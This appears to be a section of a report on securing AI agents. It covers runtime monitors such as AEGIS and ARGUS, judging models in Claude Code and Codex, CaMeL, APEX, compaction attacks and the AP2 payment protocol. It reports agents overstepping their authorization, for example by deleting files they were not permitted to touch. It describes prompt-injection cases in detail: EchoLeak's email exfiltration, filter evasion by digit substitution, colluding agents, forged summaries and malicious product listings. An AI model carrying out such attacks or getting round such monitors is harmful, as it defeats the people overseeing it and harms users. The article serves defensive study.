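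Each agent gets a profile of what its task requires: which folders it may read, which addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may run, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the software that assigns work to machines, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

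A collector on each machine sends a signed report to a central verifier, once a second by default. The report lists the files the agent touched, how much data it moved, and a hash of its process state. The verifier compares the report with the profile and grades any violation. For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the job down. For worse ones, it cuts off access to the shared files, suspends the job, or kills it and revokes the agent's credentials.

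Li and colleagues built four attacks to test it:

- Poisoned shared data. The attacker hides instructions in a file that the agent will read as scientific data, such as the header of an astronomical image.
- A shared machine. The attacker's own job runs on the same computer and leaves instructions in a temporary folder that all users can read.
- A compromised tool. The agent calls a tool on purpose, and the tool's output contains the attacker's instructions.
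- Two agents working together. One hijacked agent copies data to a shared folder, and another picks it up and sends it out. Each looks normal alone, so the verifier raises an alert when one agent reads a path that another has recently written to.

Li and colleagues are particularly worried about data leaving over the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, which the site has to allow. AEGIS doesn't decrypt that traffic and instead relies on what the agent opened beforehand and how much it sent. A hijacked agent can therefore leak files it was allowed to read without breaking any rule in the profile, as long as it does so slowly enough to stay within its data allowance. Li and colleagues accept that anything a profile leaves open is not a violation, and recommend that people review the profiles wherever security matters most.

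### Three attacks out of four

On a real server, AEGIS detected every attack in each of its three trials. The median delay was half a second, mostly because reports came one second apart and the researchers launched the attacks halfway between them. An attack that began just after a report would go undetected for nearly a second. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds.

The paper's headline percentages come from a simulated version of the same attacks. AEGIS detected three of the four attacks (75%) with limits on behaviour alone, and all four (100%) when the researchers added signatures, which are patterns found in known prompt injections. There were only four attacks, and the people who built the monitor wrote them all, so neither figure estimates how often AEGIS would catch a new attacker.

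The 75% also depends on how Li and colleagues set up the comparison. They paired each of four checks with a different attack. Switching off the signatures lets the compromised tool through, and switching off the data limits, the sensitive-file check or the alert for cooperating agents lets through one of the other three attacks, so the score is 75% each time. A profile that only restricted folders detected none of the four. A site that installed AEGIS and wrote a simple list of allowed folders would therefore get much less protection than the 75% suggests.

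Missing the attack that needed signatures to be detected is worrying, because signatures are the easiest check to evade. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hackett and colleagues in which replacing letters with digits in an injected instruction got it past commercial filters up to 100% of the time. The target model still followed the altered instruction.

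Li and colleagues found no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions would still have about a one-in-nine chance of flagging none of the 42. At that 5% rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day would set off about 50 false alarms.

The monitoring adds little overhead. At one report a second, the verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. File reads slowed by up to 28% in a test that only read files, which Li and colleagues regard as a worst case.

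### Evidence signed by software

The word "attestation" in the AEGIS paper's title refers to a log of what the agent did, signed by an ordinary program running on the machine. Unlike the chip-signed reports described earlier, this log covers the agent's behaviour, but it is only as trustworthy as the software that produced it.

In their threat model, Li and colleagues assume an honest kernel, an honest collector, an uncompromised scheduler, and an attacker who does not begin with root access, meaning full administrative control of the machine. Someone with root access could stop the collector, feed it false events, or probably use its key to sign a clean report. The verifier sends random challenges to prevent late reports, but a false report can still answer a challenge on time.

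An attacker could also start without root access and gain it later. A hijacked agent that can run programs can try to exploit a flaw in the kernel, and if it succeeds, nobody can rely on the reports from that machine. Running the kernel and the collector inside a TEE would let the verifier confirm that the right versions had started, but not that they remained intact afterwards.

AEGIS is still a reasonable design for a supercomputing centre. The centre owns the machines and wants to monitor agents that its users bring in, so it has little reason to fear its own administrators. AEGIS would not help a company that rents machines and wants protection from their owner.

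### Blocking before and detecting after

The Cedar gateway allows or blocks a tool call before the bank receives anything, while AEGIS reports actions after they have happened. If a bank transfer cannot be reversed, an alarm half a second later is too late to stop it. AEGIS can also be too late to protect small secrets. In the trials on the real server, between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before it raised an alarm, which is enough for a password or an encryption key.

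Bulk theft is slow enough for AEGIS to interrupt. A link of ten gigabits per second carries about 1.25 gigabytes each second, so an attacker copying a hundred-terabyte dataset would have taken almost none of it before AEGIS suspended the job. Checking afterwards also lets the verifier combine events from many machines, and an outage in the verifier doesn't stop anyone's work, whereas a gateway outage stops every payment.

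Kashyap and colleagues' ARGUS also monitors the kernel with eBPF, but it holds a suspicious operation before it completes. It then compares the operation with the user's original request, which is a kind of intent check. If the two don't match, ARGUS kills only the offending subprocess and reports the blocked operation to the agent, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

Kashyap and colleagues tested ARGUS in 126 attack runs covering nine types of attack and four language models. It blocked 74.1% of them on average, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model, and the agents still completed about 97% of their ordinary tasks. This is also the developers' own benchmark, but it is much larger than four attacks, and its threat model lets the attacker know how the defence works. An attacker who gets through about a quarter of the time can try again by sending more emails.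 Like AEGIS, ARGUS assumes that the kernel has not been compromised.

The gateway and the AEGIS monitor also work from different information. The gateway receives the payment as separate fields, so it can distinguish the paper supplier's account from a stranger's. AEGIS would record only that the agent connected to the bank and sent a few hundred bytes, so the two payments would look much the same. If the agent reads the payroll folder with a shell command, AEGIS records the file's name, but the gateway receives no call to check. An agent that can both spend money and run commands needs controls in both places.

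### NIST's project on agent identity

AWS's session tokens work only within AWS, and AEGIS is a research prototype. NIST is trying to work out how agents from different companies could rely on common standards. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues from February 5 to April 2, 2026. The NCCoE plans to build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to them.

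The paper lists six sets of standards under consideration. MCP and OAuth are familiar from the invoice agent. OpenID Connect confirms who has logged in. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and its companion software, SPIRE, checks a program before giving it one. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, which would let a company retire an agent everywhere at once. Next Generation Access Control covers the scope check. It represents permissions as a graph of users, resources and attributes, and can change them in response to events.

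None of the six requires a key held in a chip. The paper leaves open whether identities should be tied to hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and each choice has a practical drawback. A cloud company may restart an agent on a different machine at any time, so an identity tied to one chip would need replacing after every move. An identity tied to the measurement of approved code could move to any genuine TEE, but it would need replacing after every software update.

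The project covers agents inside a company, where one organization controls both the agent and most of what it can reach. It leaves one of the harder cases to a later phase: agents from untrusted outside parties, such as other companies' invoice agents dealing with a payment service.

By November 2026 NIST had published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI". According to the page, the project is still soliciting comments, which the centre will review as they arrive instead of setting another deadline. Booth and colleagues ask the public, among other questions, how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

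## Checking intent: the EchoLeak flaw, judging models and CaMeL

A hijacked agent can do harm without breaking any permission rule. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and files, had a flaw that allowed this. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (official catalogue number CVE-2025-32711).

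### A leak with every permission in order

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the EchoLeak flaw the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in commercial use. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and includes confidential details in a web address in its answer. The employee's app automatically requests that address when it displays the answer, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

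Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft knows of no attack on a customer. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes a similar flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. That data left from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring its own network might have seen nothing.

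EchoLeak would have passed an identity check, because the employee had logged in and the real Copilot was answering. It would also have passed a scope check, because Copilot may read whatever the employee may read. Narrower permissions would have helped, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside email out of some Copilot searches. Excluding outside email wouldn't work for the invoice agent, which has to read it.

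Remote attestation would have reported that the code was genuine and unmodified, because the attack arrived later, in an email, which attestation does not measure. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that programmers fix an ordinary cloud service's logic in advance, whereas the text an agent reads can change what the agent does next.

### A second model as judge

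A second model can check intent by comparing each proposed action with what the user asked for. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this in its "auto mode". Fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading a file, and a judging model reviews riskier ones, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the judge towards a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier calls because injected text would be there. If the invoice agent had such a judge, the text of a fraudulent email would not reach the judge directly. But the judge would see the payee's account number with nothing to show whether it came from the supplier records or the email.

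The judge first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second pass cut that to 0.4%. But the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

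People may catch fewer dangerous commands than a judging model does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's actions, and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the judging model stopped 89%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the practice environment, so the result probably understates how careful engineers are with their own systems. Still, users of the real product approve 97% of the requests they see.

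A judge can also work alongside written rules. In a test of 630 actions in *AgentTrust* (2026), rules alone missed 6.1% of the harmful ones. Adding a judge that intervened only when confident cut this to 0.9%, with false alarms unchanged at 2.1%.

The newest figures, published in November 2026, are much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, tested the judges in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

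| Test | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overstepping, 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | not measured |
| *AgentTrust*: 630 actions, rules plus judge | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: Codex | 93% | 10% |
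| Yang and colleagues: Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, none of the three judges blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The most likely reason these results differ from Anthropic's is that the forbidden actions looked less suspicious. Anthropic's planted commands were plainly dangerous, but deleting a colleague's old test files looks just like deleting one's own. Fraudulent invoices are closer to the file deletion, because a $3,200 payment to a stranger looks much like one to a paper supplier.

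### Attackers who adapt

Miss rates on a fixed set of tests are also weak evidence of how a judge would fare against an attacker who can try again. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic also reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no judge, so the test shows little about what the judge adds. The Codex results are more informative, because OpenAI's model was easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewing model and 5.83% with one. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks used on both products against an older Claude model, not against the judges.

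In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output), revising their attacks according to how each defence responded. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

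Four of the 12 defenses were filters that screen text for attacks. Three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. MELON, which looks for tool calls that the agent would make even without the user's request, comes closest to an intent check. Attacks got past it 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

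Claude Code's judge was not among the 12, and it is harder to attack than a text filter because it doesn't read the untrusted material. However, it reads tool calls written by the agent, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can influence the judge indirectly. Repeated attempts would also help an attacker, even one who learned nothing from the failures. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting past a judge, sending 20 would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but only as one part of a defence.

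### CaMeL: a plan the email cannot change

CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), sets the agent's steps before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, rather than trying to recognize attacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model with no tools extracts facts from emails and documents. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and tracks where every value came from.

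Suppose a user asks the invoice agent to pay the paper supplier's November invoice from the operating account. The privileged model might write:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Paper Supplier", month="November")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and number", email)
payee   = supplier_records("Paper Supplier").account
pay(source="operating", to=payee,
    amount=invoice.amount, reference=invoice.number)
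```

The privileged model writes this program without seeing the email. If the email contains an instruction to also send $4,800 to another account, the program has no step for that, and the quarantined model can't add one. If the email contains new bank details, the payment still goes to the account in the supplier records.

An attacker can still change the values the program handles. The email could make the quarantined model report an amount of $4,900 instead of $3,200, and the program would pass that figure to the bank. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of its sources and who may read it. In this example, "operating" comes from the user, the payee from the company's records, and the amount from an outsider's email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule that examines the call, its values and their sources, then allows or denies the call.

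Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a strict rule, which forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would stop the $4,900 payment but also the genuine $3,200 one, because that amount comes from the email too. A more practical rule would accept an amount from an email if it matched a purchase order in the company's own system, and would otherwise ask a person. Somebody has to write that rule and decide which sources count as trusted. If an attacker could edit the supplier records, every check would pass and CaMeL would send the money to the wrong account.

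CaMeL checks each call as it happens. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, also checks the whole program before it starts. In one of their examples, a rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT finds the gap before the program runs and describes it to the privileged model, which can then add the missing step.

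### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps its program allows, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices at once and holds the others, a false due date can trigger an early payment.

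AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, has agents do tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack while reading material that contains planted instructions. *APEX* (2026) compares several defences on it, including CaMeL and a newer one, also called APEX:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
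| None | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 74.9% | 1.1% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped most of the attacks that had worked on the undefended agent, but it completed about 12 fewer of every hundred ordinary tasks. Part of that drop comes from its design, because a request such as "read this message and deal with whatever it raises" is hard to turn into a program before anyone has read the message. Under attack, though, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent.

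CaMeL did less well on a second test, which included the attacker's own tools alongside the legitimate ones. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% with no defence. A plausible reason for the weaker result is that CaMeL trusts the list of tools, so a malicious tool with an attractive description can get into the program at the planning stage. On a subset of those cases, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%.

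The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The summary included an instruction hidden in the database, which the system correctly treated as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into a written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

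Across the researchers' wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. No attack succeeded when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the channels separated, though the drop was smaller with more capable models.

CaMeL's rules also have to cover every way data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left when an app displayed an answer, which many designers wouldn't think of as a tool call. A CaMeL version of Copilot would have needed to check that step as strictly as it would check an outgoing email.

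### APEX: checking only what leaves the agent

*APEX* runs its check at what it calls the execution boundary, where the agent acts on the outside world or releases an answer. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and how to derive each value in them. Unlike CaMeL's program, the contract doesn't fix the steps. The agent can read the email and then decide how to proceed, which probably helps explain why it completes more tasks.

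For the November invoice, the contract might permit one payment of the invoiced amount to the account listed in the supplier records. When the agent proposes the payment, APEX recalculates the permitted values from its log of tool results and compares them with the proposal. A payment to any other account fails, whatever led the agent to propose it.

APEX can also replace an account number in an untrusted email with a marker, a unique and unpredictable string that wouldn't reach a payment by any permitted route. If the marker turns up as the payee, the agent took the account number from the email, so APEX blocks the payment. It can then hand the task to a new agent that hasn't read the malicious text.

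No attack succeeded on five of the six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. Attacks that other researchers designed to adapt to defences also failed on all three benchmarks where the APEX team tried them. These are strong results, but the team tested its own system, and the tests didn't include the human attackers who did best against the 12 earlier defences.

APEX acknowledges that if the task permits both an action and the information that goes into it, the check passes even when the result is harmful. A user who asks for a reply based on an email thread has allowed the whole thread to shape the reply, including any part that an attacker wrote. For the invoice agent, the check also passes an inflated amount on the supplier's invoice unless the contract requires a matching purchase order.

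### When a summary replaces the user's words

All of these checks depend on a record of what the user asked for, and that record can change during a long session. A model can read only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every compaction inserted its summary into the conversation as if the user had written it. The summary may repeat text from emails and documents, so a check that reads the latest user message can mistake an attacker's text for the user's.

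Fei and colleagues tested this on Progent, a defence that has a model write a list of permitted tool calls based on the user's request. In one experiment, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account as plain fact. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its new list permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the list and 59% with another. The list never permitted that payment when Progent worked from the user's own messages. When an agent acted on the lists made from summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

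The summarising models were good at spotting instructions. In a related test, the attacker's account number arrived as part of a command, and the models flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely flagged an account number that a document simply stated.

Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness has no purely textual cure. Take any checker that sees text but not who wrote it. Let *g* be the probability that it allows a payment when a genuine source wrote the record containing the account number, and *f* the probability when an attacker did. Then

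g − f ≤ D

where D measures how far apart genuine and forged texts are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of texts, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. The proof rests on the fact that the checker's decision depends only on the text, so it can treat the two cases differently only as far as the texts themselves differ. If D is 0.1, a checker that allows 95% of genuine payments must allow at least 85% of forged ones. An attacker who copies the format and typical values of genuine records exactly brings D to zero, and then neither a better prompt nor a larger model helps.

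The proposed remedy is to keep a record of who wrote what. When a user message arrives, software computes a code from the message and a secret key, attaches it, and carries the message past the compaction unchanged. Progent reads only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. The codes also cover the order and number of messages, so an attacker can't replay an old request or drop a cancellation. If anything fails to match, the agent gets no permissions.

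In 40 attacked runs, seven attacks succeeded without this protection, and none succeeded with it while the agent was reading the summary. The check takes less than half a millisecond. The agent must not be able to reach the key, so Fei and colleagues recommend isolating the two when the agent can run code on the same machine.

Writing the list of permissions only once, at the start, is simpler, but the agent then completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new list for each request. CaMeL, which attaches authority to individual values, held up fairly well, with attacks succeeding in 3 of 36 runs after compaction.

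OpenAI changed Codex in October 2026 so that its reviewing model treats summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues altered a stored summary to say that the user wanted a payment sent to the attacker. The older version approved the payment in 5 of 33 tries and the newer one in none.

### Can anyone state their intent in advance?

One objection to all these designs is that people can't list everything they want before the work begins. Results from Yang and colleagues seem to support this. Agents in their study proposed 143 forbidden actions, and 132 of those broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Nothing in either source would have shown a judge, for example, that "delete the old files" meant only the user's own files.

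Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger judge missed at least as many forbidden actions as the default one. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger judge refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files, jobs or services the agent could change and in which part of the system. On the 132 actions, the judges' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the judges also blocked far fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed a forbidden action. Eight different sentences covered every task, which suggests that an administrator could write many of these limits once, as standing policy.

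This is the best case, because the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. A real administrator would leave things out. Even with complete rules, the judges made mistakes that a policy engine wouldn't. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Judges can also disagree about what a permission's wording covers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that an automated judge and a human agreed on 97% of authorization decisions in a validation sample, and describes a case in which the human read the permission more narrowly.

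The objection is much stronger when the user lets someone else's text determine what the agent does. *APEX* gives the example of asking an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email. Nobody can list those actions beforehand, because they depend on the email's contents. The user can still limit which senders may give instructions and which actions those instructions can trigger.

In the case of the supplier's change of bank details, the finance department's intent is clear, and the only doubt is whether the email is genuine. The proof by Fei and colleagues implies that even careful reading can't expose a good enough forgery, so someone has to authenticate the source, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

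For payments, a company needs to specify only where the payee's account details must come from, what the amount must match and when to ask a person, not describe its intentions completely. Software can enforce those limits even if the agent is hijacked. But this all happens on the company's side, so the bank has no evidence of what the user wanted unless the user signs the limits in a form the bank can check.

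## Signed purchase instructions: the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign spending limits in a form that shops and payment companies can check. Google announced it in September 2025 for agents that shop on someone's behalf. More than 60 companies backed the launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

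Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkeys (login keys kept on a phone or computer). PPC Land dates the announcement to April 28, 2026, and reports that Mastercard contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent. According to PYMNTS, a FIDO working group on payments will review and develop both. On the same day, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which lets an agent buy things after the user has left.

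*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, found that there was no complete public deployment to test and that Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. Researchers have therefore tested sample code and systems they built themselves.

### Two mandates and a signed cart

In AP2, a mandate is a signed authorization. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that cart. The 2025 version had three mandates, for intent, cart and payment, and some researchers still use those names.

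The agent drafts both mandates but can't approve them for the user. A separate program called the trusted surface displays them, gets the user's consent and has them signed. It can be a phone wallet, a browser or part of the shopping app, but it must not use a language model. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and releases a payment token for the purchase. The merchant's payment processor then collects the money.

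A closed mandate covers one finished cart. An open mandate sets limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet.

| Mandate | Main fields | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout | the merchant's signed cart and its hash | the user's side, or the agent if the user is away | merchant |
| Closed Payment | the same hash, payee, amount, card or account | the user's side, or the agent if the user is away | credential provider, payment network, payment processor |
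| Open Checkout | allowed merchants, acceptable items, quantities, the agent's public key | the user's side | merchant |
| Open Payment | amount range, allowed payees and cards, dates, the agent's public key | the user's side | credential provider, payment network, payment processor |

The merchant signs the cart first, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed cart. If someone changes the price from $118 to $180, or attaches the Payment Mandate to a different cart, the hashes no longer match and the verifiers refuse the purchase.

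"The user's side" in the table can mean two different signers. The user can sign with the key of their own credential, perhaps held in a phone wallet. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign with a company key after its app has obtained the user's consent. The merchant then relies on the company's statement that the user agreed, so it has to trust each such company. The company also has to keep its key out of the agent's reach.

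### Buying with the user present

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs it, and the agent selects a card. The trusted surface shows the user the finished cart and the amount. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the two closed mandates.

The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues the token. The merchant receives the token and the Checkout Mandate, and confirms that the mandate matches the cart the merchant signed. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the same cart. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt containing the hash of the mandate they acted on.

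For the user, this is close to an ordinary online checkout with better records. According to the specification, a traditional checkout can often replace it.

### Buying after the user has left

An agent that waits for a price to drop may need to buy when the user isn't available to approve the purchase with a fingerprint, so the user signs open mandates in advance. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the verifiers check that the user's open mandates name that key. As with the key-bound tokens described earlier, a thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's key.

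The merchant compares the cart with the limits in the open Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider does the same for the payment. If a verifier doesn't recognize a limit, the check fails. The agent can hide limits that are irrelevant to a purchase, so a merchant doesn't have to learn which competitors the user approved.

AP2's weakest point is the reuse of an authorization. Suppose the user authorizes one purchase and a hijacked agent signs closed mandates for five carts. AP2 forbids this, but the rule is for the agent's own software to follow. The specification allows the credential provider, payment network and processor to reject overlapping uses but doesn't require them to. How much the user can lose therefore depends partly on whether one of those companies tracks how the authorization is used.

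### Running shoes under $120

Suppose a user asks for "running shoes under $120" and goes to bed. The agent first has to turn those words into fields.

The price limit is easy to specify as a maximum of 11,999 cents. It applies to the whole payment, so a $118 pair with $7 shipping would fail. Programmers still have to be careful with units, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives it as 100.50 in the short example beneath that definition.

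"Running shoes" is harder to specify, because the standard limit on items is a list of product identifiers. To fill in that list, the agent has to search the shops before the user leaves and find, say, 30 acceptable pairs, and few people would check them all. If the agent leaves the list out, the mandate permits anything the approved shops sell for less than $120. A merchant that finds the request too vague can bring the user back to confirm, but it doesn't have to.

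Overnight, the agent buys a pair on the list for $118, including shipping. They are stiff racing shoes, and the user wanted something soft for slow jogs. Every check passes, and the records prove the following:

- The merchant offered this pair for $118 on the terms in the signed cart.
- The user's key, or the agent provider's, signed limits that include this pair, this shop and this amount.
- Someone with use of the agent's key chose this cart.

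The signatures don't prove that the 30 pairs matched what the user meant by running shoes, or that the agent had a good reason to choose this one. The standard fields have no place for the user's original words, so the merchant and the payment companies couldn't compare the shoes with the request. The judging models described earlier could try to do so before the agent signs, though they would sometimes be wrong. But the user never mentioned softness, so the agent would have had to ask whether it mattered.

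If the user had been present, they would have seen the pair before paying. That would have helped only if the approval screen showed enough for them to spot the problem.

### A key in the user's phone

Many phones can keep a signing key in a security chip, where it is hard to copy, and require a fingerprint or PIN before each signature. A hijacked agent in a data centre could draft a mandate but couldn't get it signed unless someone provided the fingerprint or PIN on the phone. This is an improvement on the invoice agent's chip, which signs whatever its software sends.

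AP2's current models don't depend on such a key. The documentation mentions passkeys and hardware-attested keys as other ways to establish trust that AP2's developers could explore later. If the agent's provider signs for the user, the signing key belongs to the provider and may never be on the phone.

A similar approval can cover tasks other than shopping. In a blog post promoting their own framework, embesozzi describes an agent that lists every step of a job, such as replacing two passwords and updating the systems that use them. One passkey approval signs the whole list, and an enforcement point blocks any action not on the list. The post gives no test results.

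The chip can't check what the user saw, because other software draws the screen. In one example in AP2's documentation, for the purchase of a $150 rabbit, the agent's request to the wallet has one part with text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandates to sign. A hijacked agent could write $15 in the screen text and $150 in the mandates. If the wallet didn't compare them, the user would see $15 and approve a $150 payment with a genuine fingerprint.

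The trusted surface is supposed to prevent this by displaying the mandate's actual contents. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the surface sign only the exact data it displayed. They also list a cruder threat, in which malicious software shows the user a decoy and gets the real mandate signed instead.

Even an accurate screen doesn't protect a user who approves whatever it shows. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50. The merchant writes on its page that checkout may need up to $80 of headroom, and its quoting tool leaves out the payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent should have objected, but a change to its instructions had made it more lenient. The screen shows the $80 ceiling and the missing restriction, the user accepts the explanation, and the merchant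 charges $80 for the same camera. A fingerprint check would not have prevented this, because it confirms only who approved the purchase.

### Tests with misleading product pages

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) published the first attack tests in *Whispers of Wealth*, using a shopping agent modeled on the original version of AP2. They hid an instruction in one product's description and asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In ten other trials, a malicious user tried to talk the agent into revealing another customer's data and succeeded twice. The tests covered one task with one model, and the user must still approve a product that the agent ranks first.

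Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger study on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They played a dishonest merchant who controls the text and order of its own listings and the contents of the carts it signs. They tried three attacks, all hidden in the text of the listings:

- An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 90% of 50 trials. The lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no mandate could have stopped it.
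- An instruction to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price, worked in 56% of 50 trials.
- A false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued and a dearer one replaced it, changed the agent's recommendation in 73.3% of 90 trials.

Rewording the first two attacks over three rounds raised their success rates from 32% and 14% to the figures above. The agents ran on Google's small, inexpensive Flash-Lite models, the kind AP2's samples use by default. The third attack was tested on a newer Flash-Lite model than the other two, and worked only 23.3% of the time on the older one.

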